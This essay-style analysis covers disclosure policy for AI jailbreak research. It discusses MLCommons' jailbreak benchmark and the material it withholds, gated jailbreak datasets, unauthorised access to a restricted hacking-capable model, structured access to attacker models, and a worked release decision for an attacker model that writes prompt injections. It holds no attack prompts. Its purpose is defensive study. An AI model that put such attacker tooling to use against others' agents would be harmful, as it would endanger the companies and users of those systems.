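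Anthropic had never claimed that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. It planned to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and to detect and shut down any that succeeded. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. This plan is close to what Peng and colleagues recommended in 2024, and it depends on people reporting jailbreaks to the developer. If a narrow jailbreak is enough to get a model withdrawn from hundreds of millions of users, some researchers may hesitate to report one, while the prospect of a withdrawal may give others a new reason to do so.

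Fable 5 was back by 2 July, when Moussouris argued in a second post that the suspension hadn't slowed Chinese developers. She was still dissatisfied because the model's safeguards continued to turn away people doing defensive work. Tests of new filters can easily miss this problem. Peng and colleagues found that theirs refused few additional harmless prompts, but they measured this on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. A security engineer's harmless requests look much more like an attacker's, so a filter that learns from each newly published jailbreak may end up refusing them.

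## Releasing part of the material, or releasing it to vetted people

A team that wants neither full release nor full secrecy can publish the harmless components, show the rest only to vetted people, or let outsiders use a tool without giving them a copy. Some teams delay release. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM promised to release their code and data after coordinated disclosure ended.

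### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, explains its release decisions more fully than most teams do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and hate. Each model got every request in plain form and in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the paper calls the resilience gap.

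| | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap; results by hazard and by type of attack, pooled over all models | Each model's results by hazard or by type of attack |
| Attacks | A classification of jailbreak techniques | The list of attacks used, the prompts, templates and code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and thresholds |

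MLCommons reserves the withheld material for "authorized auditors and trusted researchers", citing the risks of misuse and cheating. All the attacks came from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a skilled attacker could find the techniques anyway. But the team tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the most effective ones, so the finished prompts would save an attacker that work. Cheating would be a concern even without malicious users, because developers could train on the prompts or tune their models to score well with the judge.

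### Irreversible publication and worst realistic harm

MLCommons treats every decision to publish as irreversible and judges material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the typical harm.

The first rule favours waiting when a team is unsure, because the team can publish a withheld file later but can't take back a published one. The rule doesn't account for the permanent damage that waiting can also do, for instance if a criminal robs a company that would have blocked the attack if it had known about it.

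The second rule matters most for mixed collections. If 999 prompts in an archive produce rude jokes and one produces instructions for spreading a disease, the typical harm is trivial, but this rule bases the decision on that one prompt. The limit to realistic harms is important, because people can imagine a catastrophe starting from almost any file. MLCommons therefore asked narrower questions about each category, including how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

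For weapons of mass destruction, the worst outcome is catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. MLCommons expects never to publish more detailed results in this category than those pooled over all models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each model in future, after child-safety experts said these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. That seems reasonable even though the content has no lawful purpose, because a score for how often a model fails contains none of the harmful material.

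### Why sensitive results need error margins

The MLCommons consortium adopted a member organisation's proposal to publish a named model's results for a hazard only with margins of error, because results this sensitive have to be accurate. Version 1.0 can't meet this condition, so it leaves out those results for every hazard.

One problem is that there are few requests. If a model responds unsafely to one of the 24 plain requests about weapons, its measured rate is about 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 21%. The attacks produce more responses, but every attack is a rewrite of one of the same 24 requests. A developer could lose customers over a difference due to chance.

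The other problem is the judge, which outputs only yes or no, so MLCommons could calculate a margin of error for sampling but not for the judge's mistakes. Maple and colleagues report that the judge labeled 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe.

These error rates don't fit the benchmark's own results. If a share $p$ of the responses is really unsafe, a judge with those error rates would flag

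$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1-p)$$

of them. That is never less than 37.9%, even when every response is safe. Yet the judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack, and 11.08% without one. It must have made far fewer false accusations in the benchmark than in the test that measured its errors. Perhaps the test, which presumably used the team's 859 hand-labelled responses, contained fewer plain refusals. An auditor could find out by labelling a random sample of the benchmark's responses, but an ordinary reader has no responses to label.

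### What outsiders cannot verify

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand a disguised request, recognised the jailbreak, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't decode. They don't know which, and outsiders can examine the prompts and responses to find out only if MLCommons authorises them.

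Maple and colleagues also report that one attack mistakenly used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, although Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the models being tested. This may have made the model look worse than it is, but they calculate that dropping the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. They deserve credit for disclosing the overlap, because no reader could have spotted it without the list of attacks.

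The only outside scrutiny MLCommons has reported so far is one member organisation's review of how the team implemented the attacks. Maple and colleagues don't name the organisation or explain how a researcher could apply for access. They argue that verification should rest on retained evidence and independent review. That is a good principle, but a member's review of the attack code meets only a small part of it. If someone outside the consortium audited the scores, and the auditor's name and findings were published, that would answer most of these doubts without revealing any prompts.

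### Whether gates hold

Many teams use a simpler gate, a form people fill in before they download a dataset. Two examples on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, have quite different terms.

Hugging Face's *JailbreakQR* (2025) contains 400 jailbreak prompts with their responses, for testing judges. The access form asks for an institutional email address and an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers. Applicants who lack one of these enter "PLACEHOLDER" instead. The maintainers permanently reject anyone who supplies neither. Users must also sign an agreement that bans commercial use and sharing the data without permission. An ORCID proves little, since anyone can register for one. A permanent ban for an incomplete form is also harsh on someone who made an honest mistake.

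Hugging Face's *JBRL robustness eval* is much more sensitive. It records how a trained attacker model did on 179 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes successful responses. It had ten downloads in a month. Its notice restricts access to "authorized defensive-security research" but doesn't say who authorises it. Users share their contact details and accept the conditions, and the notice mentions no review of applicants. This seems to be a lighter check than the one on the other, less dangerous collection.

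Even a careful check on applicants gets weaker as more of them pass it, because a single recipient can post the file for everyone. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

for $n$ recipients. That is about 10% for ten people and 87% for 200. (The 1% is invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often people re-upload gated jailbreak datasets, or what share of applicants the owners approve.) A gate can probably protect a file that a dozen auditors need, but not one that a whole research field needs. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would at least help the owner trace a leak.

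Better evidence comes from a gated model. In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations. The group got in on launch day through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for the contractor, and that the group had kept using the model and still had access when the news broke. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

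The group got around the access restrictions within hours, apparently without having to defeat any check on applicants. But it could only use the model and had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. If the group had downloaded an archive or a set of weights, nobody could have undone the download.

### Using an attacker model without holding a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a general policy on that difference. A developer can let people use a trained model through an online service without giving them a copy of the file. The developer then sets rules about who may use the model and for what, monitors use, limits the number of queries and cuts off anyone who breaks the rules.

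Shevlane doubts that developers can get the same control by choosing which information to publish. He argues that instructions for a technology with good and bad uses have "no sweet spot", since people who know enough for the good uses also know enough for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them its full output.

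Under structured access to an attacker model, a company might register its AI agent with the service and prove that it controls the agent, perhaps by adding a code word to the agent's settings. The model would then attack only that agent. The service would log every attack, and its staff could close the account.

However, an attacker model's output is itself the kind of information that Shevlane wants developers to keep back. A company needs to see the attacks that beat its agent in order to fix it, and a dishonest customer could try the same attacks on other people's agents. Closing the account doesn't recall them. Suppose that such a customer receives 50 working attacks a day, that staff take 14 days to notice, and that 30% of the attacks also work elsewhere. The customer leaves with

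$$50 \times 14 \times 0.3 = 210$$

usable attacks. With a limit of ten a day and staff who notice within three days, it would be nine. A log that nobody reads doesn't help much, as the Mythos case suggests.

Requiring users to prove that they control the target model doesn't restrict access if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download a copy. For these models, the service could report success rates by type of attack without releasing the attacks. MLCommons plans to offer benchmarking as a service, which could work that way.

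Researchers can also use a service to answer many scientific questions. Shevlane suggests that they could send their analysis software to a developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. Similarly, a researcher could submit a new defence to OpenAI, which could run GPT-Red against it and report how often the attacks succeeded. Outsiders would then learn which defences hold up against a strong attacker without OpenAI releasing the weights.

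Critics object that this gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that open release doesn't really share power either, because it lets people use a technology as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. This reply is fair for most models, but weaker when outsiders want to check a company's claims about its own attacker model, since the company could deny its critics access. The results would be convincing only if an outside body decided who gets access.

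Running a service also costs money that many university labs don't have. Shevlane proposes a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

### The 2026 programmes for hacking models

AI companies already run similar programmes for models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the first version of the company's programme in February. By August it was called Daybreak, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported two new tiers, Blue and Red. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work.

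Individuals can get only the Blue tier of OpenAI's trusted cyber access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they go through a government ID check. OpenAI also requires them to have a paid plan and a physical security key. The Red tier is for approved organisations, and access to the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and a list of permitted internet addresses. The lower refusal setting stays off until both an administrator and the user switch it on.

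OpenAI's contract includes many of the terms an attacker-model service would need. Only named credentials work, customers must report suspected misuse, and OpenAI can suspend anyone at its discretion. A customer that breaks the terms must also pay for third-party claims. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI allows users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but it describes no technical check for ownership or permission and seems to rely on monitoring and users' promises. An attacker-model service could enforce this rule more strictly because it would send the attacks itself.

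Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers. Some requests, including ransomware development, stay blocked for everyone, according to a letter from Anthropic's safeguards team hosted by Fintable (2026). The letter also explains how approved users can report a wrongly blocked request. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to store, evidently because the company wanted to be able to review what people had done.

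These programmes show that a company can check identities and withdraw access on a large scale. After fixing a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed an unspecified number of individual accounts from the Blue tier, apologised and told the users to apply again. But neither company appears to have published how many people apply, how many it approves, or how many approved users it later catches misusing a model. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the checks stop malicious applicants or mostly inconvenience honest ones.

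### Who gets left out

Vetting excludes some honest applicants. Anthropic expects to decline some eligible applications by mistake and offers appeals. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn or explain a failed verification, and its programme isn't available in every region.

Independent researchers find it harder to get access, and the access they can get is more limited. At Anthropic, they and freelance bug hunters can apply only for the Defense tier. One security writer, AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours, and guessed that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation. This is only one anecdote, and the writer had such work to show. A talented student in a country with few security companies may have none.

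Cost can also limit who gets access. Nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software can request a subsidy through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but it isn't guaranteed.

Vetting of this kind would exclude some people who do useful work on jailbreaks. Owiredu-Ashley trained the ADVERSA attacker as an independent project, and a rule requiring an institutional email address could have excluded such a researcher while admitting every first-year student at a large university. It would be fairer to accept earlier publications or a reference from another researcher, answer applications by a fixed date, and give a reason for each refusal. These changes would take staff time but wouldn't make it much easier for a criminal to get access.

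### A worked decision

Suppose a university lab has trained an attacker model that writes prompt injections and some jailbreaks. The lab also has an archive of 3,000 successful attacks and the responses to them. It has told the affected developers and run a few tests before deciding what to release.

| Test or fact (all invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker model's success against current products | 30% |
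| The lab's search code with an ordinary language model | 12% |
| Best free toolkit | 10% |
| Cost of training the attacker | $400,000 |
| Archived attacks that still work on a current product | 400 of 3,000 |
| Archived responses with detailed harmful content | 200 |

The lab publishes the method because defenders need to know what kind of attack to expect, and because the $400,000 cost keeps most people from building this attacker. To check that the cost is a barrier, the lab first gives a coding agent the draft paper and a $5,000 budget. If the agent's version succeeded 25% of the time, the paper would let readers reproduce most of what the weights can do, and the lab should withhold it until developers have had time to respond.

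The lab also publishes the search code, because other researchers need it for comparisons and, with an ordinary model, it scores 12%, only two points better than a free toolkit. If it scored 25%, most of the skill would come from the code, and the lab should restrict it. The training code would save a well-funded group some weeks of work, so the lab shares it on request.

The lab sorts the prompts by whether they still work on a product that people use, including products built on open-weight models. It sends the 400 that still work only to the developers of the affected products. From the other 2,600, it publishes about 100, chosen to cover as many strategies as possible. Peng and colleagues got good results from a single example of each strategy, so defenders would gain little from the remaining 2,500. The lab repeats the test every three months to decide which prompts to add to the public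 set.

Most of the responses are harmless, such as an agent reading out a made-up file, and the lab publishes those. It withholds the 200 harmful ones and lets two outside reviewers re-score a random sample of them in confidence. If a specialist found that the harmful responses contained only what someone could find in an hour of web searching, the lab could publish shortened versions. If they contained accurate instructions that are hard to find elsewhere, the lab should destroy its copies after the review.

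The judge is a public model with two pages of instructions, so the lab releases it along with its error rates. The lab would keep the judge private if it had trained it on experts' labels to tell a correct recipe from a plausible wrong one, because someone training an attacker model could use the judge's scores as rewards. It would also keep the judge private if it planned to run a permanent leaderboard, for the same reason as MLCommons.

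The lab keeps only the weights. They raise the success rate from 12% to 30% and would save a criminal group $400,000. The worst realistic harm is that such a group hijacks agents that handle money or private files at many companies. The lab can't afford a round-the-clock service, so it takes a few requests a month, runs the attacker on agents whose owners have proved that they control them, and sends back a report. The lab should watch the 18-point gap in success rates. If a freely available model reached 28% with the lab's search code, withholding the weights would protect almost nobody, and the lab should release them. The lab can put that condition in the paper, with the date of the next test.
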